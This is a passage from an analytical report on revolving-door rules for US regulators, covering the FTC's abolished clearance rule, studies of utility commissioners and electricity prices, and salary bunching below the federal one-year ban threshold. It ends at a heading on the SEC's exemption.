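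Until September 2026, the FTC had a stricter rule than most federal agencies. Former employees could work for any company, including one they had investigated. But they needed the FTC's permission, called clearance, before they worked on any FTC matter that was pending while they were at the agency, or that directly resulted from such a matter. This applied even if they only advised colleagues and never contacted the FTC.

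According to FTC guidance for technologists, the agency denied clearance to anyone who had participated personally and substantially in the same matter. It also denied clearance to people who had not worked on the matter but had seen confidential information, such as a memo on the agency's legal theories, that could still give them an unfair advantage.

The rule could apply for many years in technology cases because the FTC often settles them with orders that last 20 years. Suppose an engineer helped investigate a company's privacy practices and later joined the company. The engineer could write new code for its privacy programme but could not help draft a routine report showing the FTC that the company was complying with the order.

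The FTC abolished the clearance requirement on September 24, 2026. Its *Rules of Practice* (2026) now matches the general federal restrictions, which cover contact with the government but not help behind the scenes.

| What a former employee wants to do | Under the clearance rule | Since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Join a company they investigated | Allowed | Allowed |
| Represent it before the FTC in a case they worked on | Forbidden for life | Forbidden for life |
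| Advise it behind the scenes on that case | Forbidden | No FTC rule against it, though lawyers' professional rules generally forbid it |
| Advise it on a pending case they only saw confidential papers about | Forbidden while the information gave an unfair advantage | No FTC rule against it, but they may not use or disclose the information |

The change therefore matters most for non-lawyers. The FTC says the old rule was unnecessary partly because bar associations already restrict behind-the-scenes work, but those restrictions don't bind economists or software engineers. The agency also says the rule discouraged economists and technologists from joining because it went further than restrictions elsewhere in government. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because a rule that deterred technologists must have restricted something that other rules allowed, even if it was redundant for lawyers.

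The FTC's remaining argument is that clearance could protect people who had broken the law. The agency had to approve any request it lacked the information to refuse, and a former employee could then cite the approval as a defence against a criminal charge. This is a weakness of permission systems, but the FTC could have fixed it by putting the burden of proof on the applicant.

Some former FTC staff had complained about the rule for years. Barrett, Moy and two colleagues argue in *Illusory Conflicts* that it deprived the agency of technical expertise. Two of the four had worked at the FTC, one as chief technologist, and they interviewed other former officials. They summarise their case in Brookings' *Outdated ethics rules may be stymieing the Federal Trade Commission's efforts*. The FTC had so few technologists, at one point only one, that each could work on many investigations. It also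 tended to treat a new investigation of a company as a continuation of an earlier one, even when the conduct was unrelated. A technologist who had worked on a Google privacy case might therefore be unable to help with any later Google case.

Barrett and colleagues were mainly concerned about people who wanted to keep investigating technology companies after leaving the FTC. The FTC's reading of the rule kept former staff out of most related investigations by state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states. According to Barrett and colleagues, some FTC technologists avoided important cases because they feared being shut out of such investigations later. Barrett and colleagues wanted a narrower definition of "the same matter", possibly a time limit, and easier clearance for work with state investigators, but they supported keeping the restrictions on people who went to work for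 the companies. The FTC's solution went much further and also let technologists advise Google or Facebook behind the scenes.

The evidence that the rule drove people away comes from personal experience and interviews. The claim is plausible, especially given how few technologists the agency had, but nobody has measured how many people declined a job or left because of the rule. The FTC gave no figures in its reasons for abolishing it. There is also no known count of how often the agency refused clearance, although applications were part of its public record. A low refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because people who expected a refusal might never have applied.

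How well restrictions work also depends on enforcement. The Tech Transparency Project reports that an inspector general found that Joshua Wright, a former FTC commissioner, had broken the lifetime ban on switching sides in an antitrust case against the chipmaker Qualcomm. The Justice Department declined to prosecute. The stricter clearance rule was still in force at the time but did not prevent the problem.

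The abolition lets researchers test the effect of a restriction at a technology regulator. A difference-in-differences study could compare the FTC with agencies that never required clearance, to see whether the change affected the recruitment of technologists or their departures to technology companies. Effects on enforcement would be harder to detect, because the FTC's priorities change with its leadership. The FTC has also deleted the provision that made clearance applications public, so researchers will no longer have a public list of the cases former staff want to work on.

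## US state utility commissioners before and after restrictions

US states adopted revolving-door laws in different years. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) uses these differences to test how the laws affected the electricity prices set by state commissions, comparing states that had adopted a law with states that had not from 1960 to 1996. Industrial customers paid less for about four years after a state adopted a law, while prices for households and commercial customers showed no clear change. Commissioners in states with restrictions also served shorter terms and had less expertise, though it is less certain that the laws were the cause.

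### How commissions set prices

Every state has a public utility commission, usually with three or five members. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in about ten.

Electricity prices mostly stay fixed until the commission holds a rate review, a series of public hearings that can take a year or more. Utilities tend to ask for a review after their costs have risen, while commissions can start one if they think a utility is earning too much (Fremeth and Holburn 2010, *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs*). Legal precedent entitles a utility to a "fair and reasonable" return on its assets but does not define how to calculate it. A commissioner who hoped to work for a utility could therefore approve a generous return without obviously breaking a rule.

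### The comparison

Law and Long use a difference-in-differences regression. It controls for each state's usual price level and long-term trend, and for fuel costs, income, population, age structure, state politics and whether voters elect the commissioners.

The laws almost never mention utility commissioners. They cover large parts of the state workforce, and Law and Long think legislatures passed them to clean up government in general. Public anger about electricity bills therefore probably did not prompt the laws. This makes the test fairer, because such anger might have led commissioners to cut prices even without the laws.

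Law and Long also checked whether electricity prices, costs, income or politics predicted when a state adopted its law. None was a statistically significant predictor. But the estimates for industrial prices were fairly large and imprecise, and prices were already rising faster in the states that adopted laws, so the test doesn't rule out a link between prices and adoption.

Many general laws are weak. In Law and Long's separate sample of 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005, about two-thirds were subject to some revolving-door law, but only 11% faced a ban on working for the utilities they had regulated. The price results therefore provide little evidence of what a strict employment ban would do.

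### A temporary fall in industrial prices

Law and Long estimated one average effect for all the years after adoption and found no statistically significant effect on any of the three prices. They then estimated the effect year by year. The table gives their coefficients as approximate percentage differences from prices more than five years before the law, after adjusting for each state's trend.

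| Time | Industrial | Residential | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years before the law (average) | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Year of adoption | −3.6 | −4.0 | −2.1 |
| 1 year after | −4.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 years after | −7.2 | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| 3 years after | −6.4 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| 4 years after | −9.4 | −3.7 | −1.3 |
| 5 years after | −4.1 | −2.9 | −1.4 |
| 6 or more years after | −5.0 | −1.4 | −0.1 |

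From adoption onward, only the industrial estimates for years one to four are statistically significant, and those for years one and three only at the weaker 10% level. The effect in year four is large. At the average industrial price of 3.65 cents per kilowatt-hour, a factory that uses 10 million kilowatt-hours a year would save about $33,000 annually.

These figures probably overstate the laws' effect, because industrial prices were already about 3.6% below the baseline in the five years before adoption. Measured from that level, the average fall over the first four years is about 3.4%, rather than 7%. Residential prices also show statistically significant dips of 3–4% three to five years before adoption, when no law was in place. Law and Long call this an anomaly in the data, but if the method can produce a dip of that size without a law, some of the industrial effect could also be noise.

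The end of the effect is also less certain than it looks. The estimate for year six onward is about as large as the one for year one, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 3%. This is consistent with either a temporary effect or a smaller lasting one. Law and Long's graphs give some support to a temporary effect. Prices in adopting states had been rising relative to prices elsewhere. The rise slowed for about three years after adoption, then resumed.

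For households, how a state chose its commissioners seems to have mattered more than revolving-door restrictions. Residential prices were about 4.5% lower where voters elected commissioners than where politicians appointed them.

### Why only industrial customers gained, and why it ended

Law and Long suggest that the laws moved influence from utilities to large industrial customers. A steelmaker, for example, wants cheap electricity and may still be free to hire a former commissioner when a utility is not. On this account, households gained nothing because elected commissioners already had a reason to keep voters' bills low. That can be only part of the explanation, since voters elected the commissioners in only about a quarter of the cases in the data.

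Industrial customers appear to have influence. In Fremeth and Holburn's study of 190 utilities between 1980 and 2000, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of power sold to industrial and commercial customers reduced the chance of a price rise in a given year by 9.2 percentage points and increased the chance of a cut by 5.9 points. But large customers may succeed because they can afford to study a utility's accounts and challenge them at hearings. Fremeth and Holburn also tested whether commissioners favoured these customers more the longer they served, as they might if the customers were gradually capturing them, and found no sign that they did.

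There is no clear sign that households paid for the industrial customers' gain, since residential prices did not rise measurably after the laws. Law and Long also don't show that industrial customers hired more former commissioners. Influence plausibly shifted to these customers, but the evidence is mostly the pattern of prices.

Their other explanation is that utilities eventually had to pass their costs on to customers. Profit margins on electricity are small, and a commission can't hold prices below costs indefinitely. Production costs were rising faster in states that adopted the laws. The timing also fits, because a utility in Fremeth and Holburn's data had a 24% chance of getting a price rise in any year, or about one every four years, so many utilities would have had a new review by the time the effect faded.

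Costs explain why a price cut might not last, but not why only industrial customers got one. The regression already accounts for fuel costs, so other costs, such as new power plants, would have to be responsible. The other explanation could still account for who gained, even if costs ended the gain.

Utilities may also have found other ways to influence commissioners. Law and Long mention lobbying and campaign contributions to elected commissioners, but they don't test either. Van Orden reports in *Power Play* that utilities gave $115 million to state candidates and parties in the 2018 election cycle. That was long after the period Law and Long studied, when federal law barred some utilities from making such contributions.

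### Would newer methods change the result?

Econometricians have since found that when states adopt laws at different times, regressions like Law and Long's partly compare new adopters with states that already have a law. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of this research, calls these "forbidden comparisons". They can bias the estimate if a law's effect changes over time, as it seems to here.

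In a hypothetical example, two states adopt laws a year apart. The price would stay at 100 without a law, and each law cuts it by 8 for one year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law in year 2) | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| State B (law in year 3) | 100 | 100 | 92 |

Comparing State A with State B between years 1 and 2 correctly gives a fall of 8. Comparing State B with State A between years 2 and 3 gives a fall of 16, because State A's price is recovering while State B's is falling. With only these two states, the regression averages the two comparisons and gives a fall of 12.

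In this example, an effect that fades makes the single estimate too large. Law and Long's single estimate was insignificant, so this problem probably didn't hide a short-lived effect, but it could have hidden one that grew slowly. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), which uses overdose deaths to illustrate the problem, explains that such regressions can give long-term effects too little or even negative weight. A law that lowered prices more each year might appear to do nothing. The state trends could also hide a lasting effect, because the regression fits them to years both before and after the law.

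Estimating each year separately does not fully solve the problem. Abraham and Sun (2018) show in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that if early and late adopters respond differently, the estimate for one year can pick up effects from other years. For instance, the large industrial figure for year four might partly reflect what happened in year two.

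The distortion may be modest here because laws were in force in only 21% of the state-years in the data, which left many states without a law for comparison. Some econometricians also think the concern is overdone. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) argues that negative weights do not necessarily disqualify an estimate, since other methods also rest on approximate assumptions. According to *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025), the older regression gives less noisy estimates, and researchers can test whether early and late adopters differ enough to bias it. Until someone runs that test on Law and Long's data, the size and timing of the industrial effect are doubtful, but there is no particular reason to think that the laws had a large effect on household prices.

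### What prices leave out

Lower prices don't always mean better regulation. If commissioners hold prices too low, utilities may invest too little, a problem Salant thought a revolving door could ease. Law and Long don't measure investment or reliability.

Prices can also change without any decision by a commissioner, because many states have clauses that adjust electricity prices automatically when fuel costs change. And a stable price can hide excessive profits. Fremeth and Holburn describe how a whistleblower at Duke Energy in North Carolina alleged that the company had understated its regulated income by $124 million between 1998 and 2000. The commission did not notice for almost three years.

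Commissions also make decisions that may take years to affect prices or never affect them, such as approving power plants and transmission lines and shaping the rules for rooftop solar panels. A commissioner could favour a future employer in any of these decisions.

### Shorter terms and less expertise

Law and Long compared former commissioners in their sample from states that banned them from working on their old cases with those from states that did not. Commissioners under the ban served 3.2 fewer years (the average for the whole sample was 6.6 years) and were 40 percentage points less likely to work in the private sector afterwards (the average was 36%). Law and Long's fuller study of the same question, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws also had less expertise.

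These comparisons don't show that the laws caused the differences. The price study follows the same states before and after their laws, while the career data compare commissioners in different states. States with strict ethics laws may choose different kinds of people in the first place. Law and Long could also trace only 97 of the 129 commissioners who left in those years, and they warn that the sample is small.

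The gap in private-sector work is suspiciously large for a rule that leaves almost every job open. If the ban had covered half the sample, a 40-point gap would mean that 16% of the commissioners it covered went to the private sector, against 56% of the rest. The ban may have discouraged some moves, but it probably wasn't the only difference between these states.

A restriction might shorten terms because each extra year in office adds to the list of cases that a commissioner can't work on later, so people who want a private career may leave sooner. Law and Long cite a report that several lawyers left New York's state government after the state restricted the jobs officials could take after leaving, in 1987. But Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) found in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* that state legislators leave office less often under such laws.

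If the laws do shorten terms, utilities might benefit. Fremeth and Holburn use commissioners' average time in office as a proxy for expertise. When this average was 2.8 years higher, the yearly chance of a price rise was 2.3 percentage points lower and the chance of a cut was 1.9 points higher. They think experienced commissioners are better at spotting when a utility earns too much and at gathering the evidence to prove it.

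Terms that are 3.2 years shorter might reduce a commission's average experience by about two years. On Fremeth and Holburn's estimates, the yearly chance of a price rise would then be one to two percentage points higher, and the chance of a cut lower by a similar amount. Although this is a rough calculation from two correlations, it suggests another reason why the fall in industrial prices might have faded. Commissioners with less hope of a utility job may be stricter at first, but their less experienced successors may find it harder to challenge a utility's figures.

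Florida's utility commission also lost some regulatory experience, though without a new restriction. Heern (2023), in *Who's controlling our energy future?*, describes how scandals over commissioners' ties to utilities led the governor to force several of them out in the late 2000s. He replaced two of them with a newspaper editor and a county accountant to avoid any connection to the industry. The share of Florida commissioners with experience in utility regulation fell from 75% to 40% after these appointments.

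Moves into industry remain common. Heern traced the later careers of 473 of the 818 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2020, and half of those traced had worked in or alongside an industry they regulated. The share among all 818 is probably lower, because many of the commissioners Heern could not trace had retired. If none of the untraced commissioners went to industry, the share would be about 29%. Many who moved started their own consulting or government relations firms, which a ban on working for utilities might not cover.

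### Regulators that do not set prices

Most technology regulators don't set prices, so a similar study would need another measure, such as the number of violations that inspectors find. Fremeth and Holburn cite research showing that more experienced Food and Drug Administration inspectors were more likely to find problems at drug factories. A study could make the same comparison among privacy or AI inspectors. But if inspectors found fewer violations, companies might be behaving better or inspectors might be missing more, so researchers would also need an independent check, such as a second inspection of a random sample.

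The cost explanation applies less to technology companies. Utilities have a legal claim to a fair return, which limits how long a strict commission can keep prices down. A company that wants to avoid a privacy order or a safety requirement usually has no such claim, so any effect of a revolving-door restriction might last longer.

Displacement between interest groups may be more relevant, because technology regulators often decide disputes between large companies. For example, app developers want lower fees from app stores, and some are rich enough to hire former officials. A hiring ban that covered only app stores could give these developers an advantage without giving ordinary users more influence. A ban that covered both sides would avoid this but leave former officials with fewer jobs that use their expertise.

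## The one-year US federal ban and its salary threshold

Staff at US federal regulators, including the FCC, the FTC and the patent office, come under section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute. Its broadest rule is a one-year representation ban that applies only to senior officials, and most staff count as senior only if their pay reaches a set threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, uses this threshold to test whether officials try to avoid the ban. It finds that officials in some agencies give up pay to stay just below the threshold, which is good evidence that those officials care about their job prospects outside government. The evidence that the ban changes how agencies regulate is weaker.

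### What section 207 forbids

| Ban | Who it covers | What they may not do | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own cases | All staff | Represent someone before the government in a specific matter they worked on | Permanent |
| Supervised cases | All staff | The same, for specific matters under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| Former agency | Senior staff | Contact their former agency for someone else about any official action | One year |
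| Foreign clients | Senior staff | Represent, help or advise a foreign government or political party | One year |

USDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026) explains that the first two bans, on switching sides, apply only to "particular matters involving specific parties". The one-year ban on contacting a former agency also covers general policy and cases that began after the official left. According to the Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee PGE Restrictions* (2026), the year starts when someone leaves a senior position. An official who spends a final year in a junior post could therefore serve out the ban while still in government.

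The pay threshold is 86.5% of the salary for level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top political appointees. It has been $197,220 since January 11, 2026. Only base pay counts, not bonuses or the extra pay for working in an expensive city. Few federal employees reach the threshold. About 70% of the staff in Kalmenovitz and colleagues' data were on the government's standard pay scale, which tops out more than $20,000 below it. Only 2.2% of the annual pay records from 2004 to 2021 were above the threshold.

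The Justice Department enforces section 207 in coordination with the Office of Government Ethics. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was wilful. A court can also impose a civil penalty of up to $50,000 or the amount the person earned from the violation, whichever is greater.

These penalties are heavy, but the rule still allows a great deal. Kalmenovitz and colleagues give the example of a senior SEC lawyer who joins a law firm with a lobbying practice. For a year, the lawyer can't write to SEC staff, sit in on a meeting with them, or send the agency comments on a proposed rule. But the lawyer can advise the firm's clients, help colleagues prepare for that meeting, and draft the comments for someone else to send. The lawyer can also discuss SEC matters with members of Congress or with other agencies.

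The one-year ban also allows former officials to take industry jobs. Eckstein and colleagues recount that Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer 83 days after leaving his post as head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The ban restricts what a former FDA head may say to the agency, but a company director may never need to contact it.

### An official just under the threshold

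Suppose a lawyer at a federal agency has a base salary of $195,000 in 2026 and expects to move to a law firm at some point. The agency offers a promotion that pays $203,000. If the lawyer accepts it, they would have to wait a year after leaving the agency before contacting it for clients. If the lawyer refuses it and stays just under $197,220, they could call former colleagues from the first day at the firm, except about cases that the bans on switching sides cover. They would earn about $6,000 a year less at the agency.

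Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model gives the largest share of pay that an official in this position would give up:

λθτ / (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of a move to the private sector, and θ is the value of a private job relative to a government one, after allowing for things like prestige and a sense of mission. The ban takes away a share τ of later private earnings. The discount rate is r, and μ is the yearly growth in pay. With λ at 12%, θ at 1, τ at 3%, r at 10% and μ at 2%, all within the paper's range, the result is 4.5%, or about $9,000. This lawyer would therefore refuse the job at $203,000 but accept one at $210,000.

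If many officials reason this way, more of them than expected should have salaries just below the threshold and fewer just above it, a pattern called bunching.

### Measuring the bunching

Kalmenovitz and colleagues obtained federal payroll data through freedom of information requests. Their abstract refers to 22 million employees, but these are annual records, so someone who worked for ten years appears ten times. They tested the 166 agencies that had enough staff near the threshold.

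For each agency, they counted the people in each $1,000 pay band and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around the threshold. The curve estimates how pay would be distributed without the ban. It also allows for the clusters of people waiting for a promotion at the top of each pay grade.

In a hypothetical agency, the curve might predict 10 people in every salary band near the threshold, but only 5 people are in each of the six bands just above it. The 30 people missing from those bands match 30 extra people in the bands just below the threshold. Half the people who would have been in the six bands therefore avoided the ban, and each gave up at most about $6,000 in salary, the width of the six bands.

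Kalmenovitz and colleagues found statistically significant bunching in 33 of the 166 agencies, including the SEC, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the National Labor Relations Board and several bank regulators. They found none at the Environmental Protection Agency, the FDA or the Federal Aviation Administration. Across the 33 agencies, the largest sacrifice by an official averaged $6,388 a year, and an average of 49% of staff responded to the ban.

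These averages are easy to overinterpret. The 49% is a share of the people who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold, although the paper describes it as a share of all staff in these agencies. Only 4.3% of the agency staff whom Kalmenovitz and colleagues could track ever earned within $5,000 below the threshold, and some of them would have done so anyway. The $6,388 is the most that people gave up, so the typical person gave up less. The paper reports this maximum as 7.4% of the average salary in these agencies, but it is only about 3.5% of the threshold salary, which is closer to what these officials earn.

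### Why the estimates keep moving

These figures come from Kalmenovitz and colleagues' October 2023 draft. The figures changed a lot during 2023 between the April conference presentation, the July draft and the October draft. Xiao (2025), one of the three researchers, lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*, so the final figures may differ again.

| | April 2023 | July 2023 | October 2023 |
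|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies with bunching | 13 | 35 | 33 |
| Staff responding in those agencies | 32% | 31% | 49% |
| Most pay given up, on average | $4,000 | $11,000 | $6,388 |
| Rules, compared with other agencies | 51% fewer | 51% fewer | 15% fewer |
| Predicted rise in leniency if Congress repealed the ban | Almost 3% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

The results differ between drafts partly because the drafts find bunching at different agencies. The July draft, for example, found bunching at two more agencies than the October draft, even though it used a stricter test of statistical significance.

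The October results also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. When Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a slightly more flexible curve, only 20 of the original 33 agencies still showed significant bunching, eight others joined the list, and the share of staff responding fell to 28%. The IRS, which supplies nearly half of all the records from the 33 agencies, was one of those that dropped out. The broad finding that some agencies show bunching holds across such checks. The paper describes the rest of the results as similar too, but the share of staff who respond could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

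Estimates for single agencies are even less certain. The estimated share at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, is 19%, with a standard error of 47 percentage points.

This makes it hard to say much about technology regulators. The FTC and the patent office each show bunching in only one of the four versions of the October analysis, and not in the same one. The FCC does not appear on any of the four lists. An agency's absence from a list is weak evidence that its staff don't care about the ban, because the method has little data to use when few of them earn close to the threshold.

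### Evidence that officials are avoiding the ban

Salaries could bunch just below $197,220 for reasons other than the ban, such as too few senior jobs or staff not wanting the extra responsibility. The best evidence against these explanations comes from the SEC. The Office of Government Ethics can exempt positions if the ban would cause an agency undue hardship, and it exempted SEC staff starting in 2003. In 2013 the SEC asked to end the exemptions, and they expired in April 2014. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found no significant bunching at the SEC while the exemptions were in place, but clear bunching afterwards. Among enforcement lawyers paid within $5,000 of the threshold, the share below it rose from 64% to 94%.

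A repeat of the analysis used a false threshold $20,000 lower, which has no legal effect. Only two agencies showed bunching there.

Another test used the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ordered many agencies to write new financial rules. This work probably made their staff more valuable to banks and law firms. Employees of these agencies became 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to earn just below the threshold, depending on how close counts as "just below", and no more likely to earn just above it. But the SEC, which wrote many of the rules, lost its exemptions a few years later, and this could explain part of the increase.

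Individual careers fit the same explanation. About 9% of staff paid within $5,000 of the threshold are promoted in a given year. Below the threshold, each $5,000 closer to it lowers the chance of promotion by 2.8 percentage points. Pay rises also shrink, but performance bonuses don't, so these people are probably not doing worse work. People who spent time just below the threshold and never crossed it were 5 percentage points more likely to leave government than colleagues with the same agency, occupation, city and starting year. Those who left were more than twice as likely to become registered lobbyists, although well under 1% did so.

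Together, these results are strong evidence that the ban causes some officials to hold down their pay. The evidence is strongest for the SEC, where the rule changed, and weaker for some other agencies on the list. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces statistics, shows some of the heaviest bunching, and the National Gallery of Art shows some too. Neither regulates an industry, so hopes of working for a regulated company can't explain the pattern. Some of their staff may have other outside jobs in mind, or the measured bunching may reflect quirks in how these agencies set pay.

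Bunching is a form of displacement, since officials move themselves out of the group the rule covers. It can also harm agencies. Over their careers, officials who bunch receive more promotions than colleagues on broadly similar pay, and their bonuses are about 22% larger. If they refuse senior posts, the agency must fill those posts with others who may be less able.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest restrictions that grow gradually with pay, so no single raise would trigger the whole ban. Congress could also define seniority by an official's duties rather than salary. Officials could still avoid the ban by refusing a senior job, but no longer by accepting slightly less pay for the same duties.

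### Do these agencies regulate more lightly?

An official who protects an outside option isn't necessarily lenient, since the schooling hypothesis predicts the opposite.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that agencies with bunching had 15% fewer sets of rules requiring paperwork from the public than other agencies, or about 9 fewer than the average of 60. Companies and other filers spent 2.1 million fewer hours a month complying with each of these agencies' rules. The researchers see this as more consistent with the capture hypothesis.

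Unlike the SEC bunching test, this comparison is not causal, because it doesn't adjust for the many differences between the two groups of agencies. The agencies without bunching include the Social Security Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which need forms from millions of people. The agencies with bunching tend to be more independent of the White House, and the industries that lobby them pay better. Any of these differences could affect how much paperwork an agency requires. A short rulebook is also a poor measure of leniency, since an agency could have few rules and enforce them strictly.

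The gap is also less precise than it looks. The regression has 27,760 observations, but these are monthly figures for only 148 agencies, and the number of rules at an agency usually changes little from month to month. The researchers warned in their July draft that bunching is not randomly assigned across agencies. Their better evidence of leniency is about SEC enforcement lawyers, who brought more cases once the ban applied to them.

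Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang find that officials with revolving-door careers are stricter than their colleagues. This could be consistent with the paperwork figures, despite the apparent conflict, because their study compares people while the figures compare agencies. Officials with industry experience could be the strictest people in an agency that has few rules.

Comparing people doesn't establish causation either, since firms may prefer to hire energetic officials, and agencies may give the hardest work to people who know the industry. But the finding makes it harder to treat a revolving-door career as a sign of leniency. So do bunchers' additional promotions and bonuses, unless agencies are rewarding leniency. Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the capture explanation.

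### What a longer ban or repeal might do

To predict the effects of changing the ban, Kalmenovitz and colleagues extended their model of the pay decision so that officials also choose how lenient to be. Greater leniency raises the private salary they can expect, but it also raises their risk of punishment increasingly fast. The number of people willing to work for the government depends on the lifetime value of starting a career there, including any later private job. The researchers then chose values for each agency that reproduced the observed bunching. The table shows the average predictions for agencies with bunching.

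| Change | Most pay given up to avoid the ban | Leniency | People willing to work in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban | +99% | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| No ban | −100% | +1.7% | +0.18% |
| Double the expected cost of leniency | −50% | −50% | −4.1% |

A two-year ban would make officials give up almost twice as much pay to avoid it, but would hardly change how they regulate. For the SEC, the model predicts that leniency would rise by 0.4%, because officials who sacrifice more pay to stay under the threshold have more reason to make their private careers lucrative.

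The small effects on leniency follow largely from the model's assumption that a one-year ban costs an official one year of private earnings out of roughly 34 remaining, or about 3%. Repeal can therefore raise the reward for leniency by at most about 3%. The same arithmetic makes a short employment ban a weak deterrent, but section 207 allows a former official to earn a private salary from the first day, so the true cost may be lower. It could also be higher, because the model leaves out the possibility that contacts and inside knowledge go out of date during the year, which would make the official worth less to employers even after the ban ended.

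The halving of leniency in the third row comes almost entirely from the equation the researchers chose for the cost of leniency. With that equation, doubling the cost cuts leniency by about half whatever the data, and the predictions for individual agencies all fall between 50.0% and 50.4%. The researchers present the result as a strong argument for closer supervision. Better supervision may well work, but this result is not evidence that it does.

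Some of the values in the model are also hard to believe. The model matches the small amount of bunching at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, only if a private job is worth just a tenth as much to the agency's staff as a government one. If so, few of them would leave for the private sector, yet about 12% leave the agency each year.

The predictions about recruitment also depend on an assumed figure for how strongly people respond to lifetime pay. The researchers took this figure from earlier work and did not observe anyone deciding whether to apply for a government job. The model covers the number of recruits but not their quality. A ban that deterred only a few people could still do harm if they were the best AI engineers or competition lawyers.

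If officials can easily avoid being covered by a rule, making the rule stricter mostly gives them more reason to do so. The model is useful for illustrating this, but its exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Is one year long enough?

The usual argument for a waiting period is that contacts and inside knowledge lose value with time. The current one-year ban covers the period of greatest risk if they lose most of their value within a year, but if they last longer, firms can wait until the ban ends and still benefit from them.

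*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, by Emery and Faccio, traces the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms. More than half of the firms had at least one person who had worked for a federal executive agency. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after they appointed a former regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years. This suggests that a recent hire can still be useful after a one-year ban has ended, although a two-year window can't show how much of the benefit comes in the second year.

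However, a longer version of the current ban might not remove the advantage. Emery and Faccio think the pattern reflects what former regulators know, and section 207 lets them share most of that knowledge from the start. A former official can explain how an agency judges bids while a colleague submits the bid. The advantage may also be harmless, since a firm that understands what an agency needs may offer it a better product. Firms might also recruit former officials because they already plan to bid for more government work, in which case they could have won more contracts anyway.

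Firms may also benefit while their future employee still works in government, before any waiting period begins. *Caught in the Revolving Door* (Katic and Kim, 2023) describes the movement of staff between firms and government as a "fleeting regulatory advantage". That fits Katic's earlier finding that seed companies lost their advantage once their future employee had left the government. A longer representation ban could discourage officials from favouring future employers only by making the later job less valuable, and it would not apply to officials below the pay threshold.

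Eckstein and colleagues measured how long officials take to move to large companies. Of the 6,430 directors and executives they studied at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, 495 had worked in the public sector. The gap between their last public job and their current position averaged 7.6 years, but the article gives the share who moved within two years as 37% in one passage and 42% in another.

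The average gap ranged from 2.8 years for people from Congress to 13.5 years for those from the Justice Department. It was 3.7 years for the Federal Reserve, 4 for the FDIC, 6 for the FDA and 11.4 for the SEC.

These averages are weaker evidence about the Justice Department and the SEC than they appear. Eckstein and colleagues measured the time until each person's current position, so any jobs in between count as part of the wait. A prosecutor who joined a law firm the day after leaving office and a company board 13 years later would appear to have waited 13 years. Lawyers from both agencies often join law firms, so the real wait before private work is probably much shorter. In addition, about 89% of the 495 people were company directors, whose work may involve little contact with a regulator.

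Some lawmakers want to extend waiting periods to six years. Eckstein and colleagues doubt that this would achieve much, because only 17.5% of the former officials joined their current company three to six years after leaving government. But that share is not negligible, and a ban on joining these companies might delay some of the faster moves to later years. More importantly, the time people take to change jobs doesn't measure how long their influence lasts. Choosing a sensible length for a representation ban would require tracking how much a former official's help is worth to a firm one, two and three years after leaving government.

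### Different rules for different agencies

Section 207 sets almost the same terms for every agency. Eckstein and colleagues would instead vary post-employment restrictions by agency, by the company a former official joins, and by the job they take there. A chief compliance officer, for example, might help a company obey the law, but might also use old contacts to weaken enforcement. Eckstein and colleagues also want agencies to collect data on where their former staff go, and companies to adopt their own policies on hiring officials.

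The uneven bunching gives this proposal some support, since the same ban seems to matter a great deal at the SEC and little at many other agencies. But writing rules from a list of agencies that changes with the shape of a curve would be risky. The average gaps before officials join large companies are no better a guide, because they leave out moves to law firms and consultancies.

Data on large companies' boards would be especially misleading about technology regulators. Eckstein and colleagues found few or no former FTC officials in their sample, and only one person who had moved from a public communications role to a communications company. These figures might lead a policymaker to conclude that neither the FTC nor the FCC has much of a revolving door, even though many of their former commissioners and senior staff work for law firms and lobbying firms that serve the same companies.

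The Office of Government Ethics can exempt positions from the one-year ban, but section 207 does not let it lengthen the ban for an agency whose former staff are unusually valuable to industry. Agencies can sometimes add their own restrictions, as the FTC did with its clearance rule, but they may then have more trouble recruiting than agencies that keep to the federal minimum.

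## SEC lawyers and bank examiners

Federal officials' salaries bunch just below the section 207 threshold, which shows that some officials want to avoid the one-year representation ban but doesn't show whether the ban changes how they regulate. That effect can be tested at the SEC because many of its senior staff were exempt until 2014. Once the ban applied, the enforcement lawyers it covered became much more likely to bring cases than colleagues who earned slightly less. This is the most direct evidence that a post-employment restriction changed regulators' conduct, but it has serious weaknesses, and an earlier study of SEC lawyers mostly supports the schooling hypothesis. US bank examiners face a stricter rule, a one-year employment ban, but no known study has measured its effect.

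### How the SEC lost its exemption

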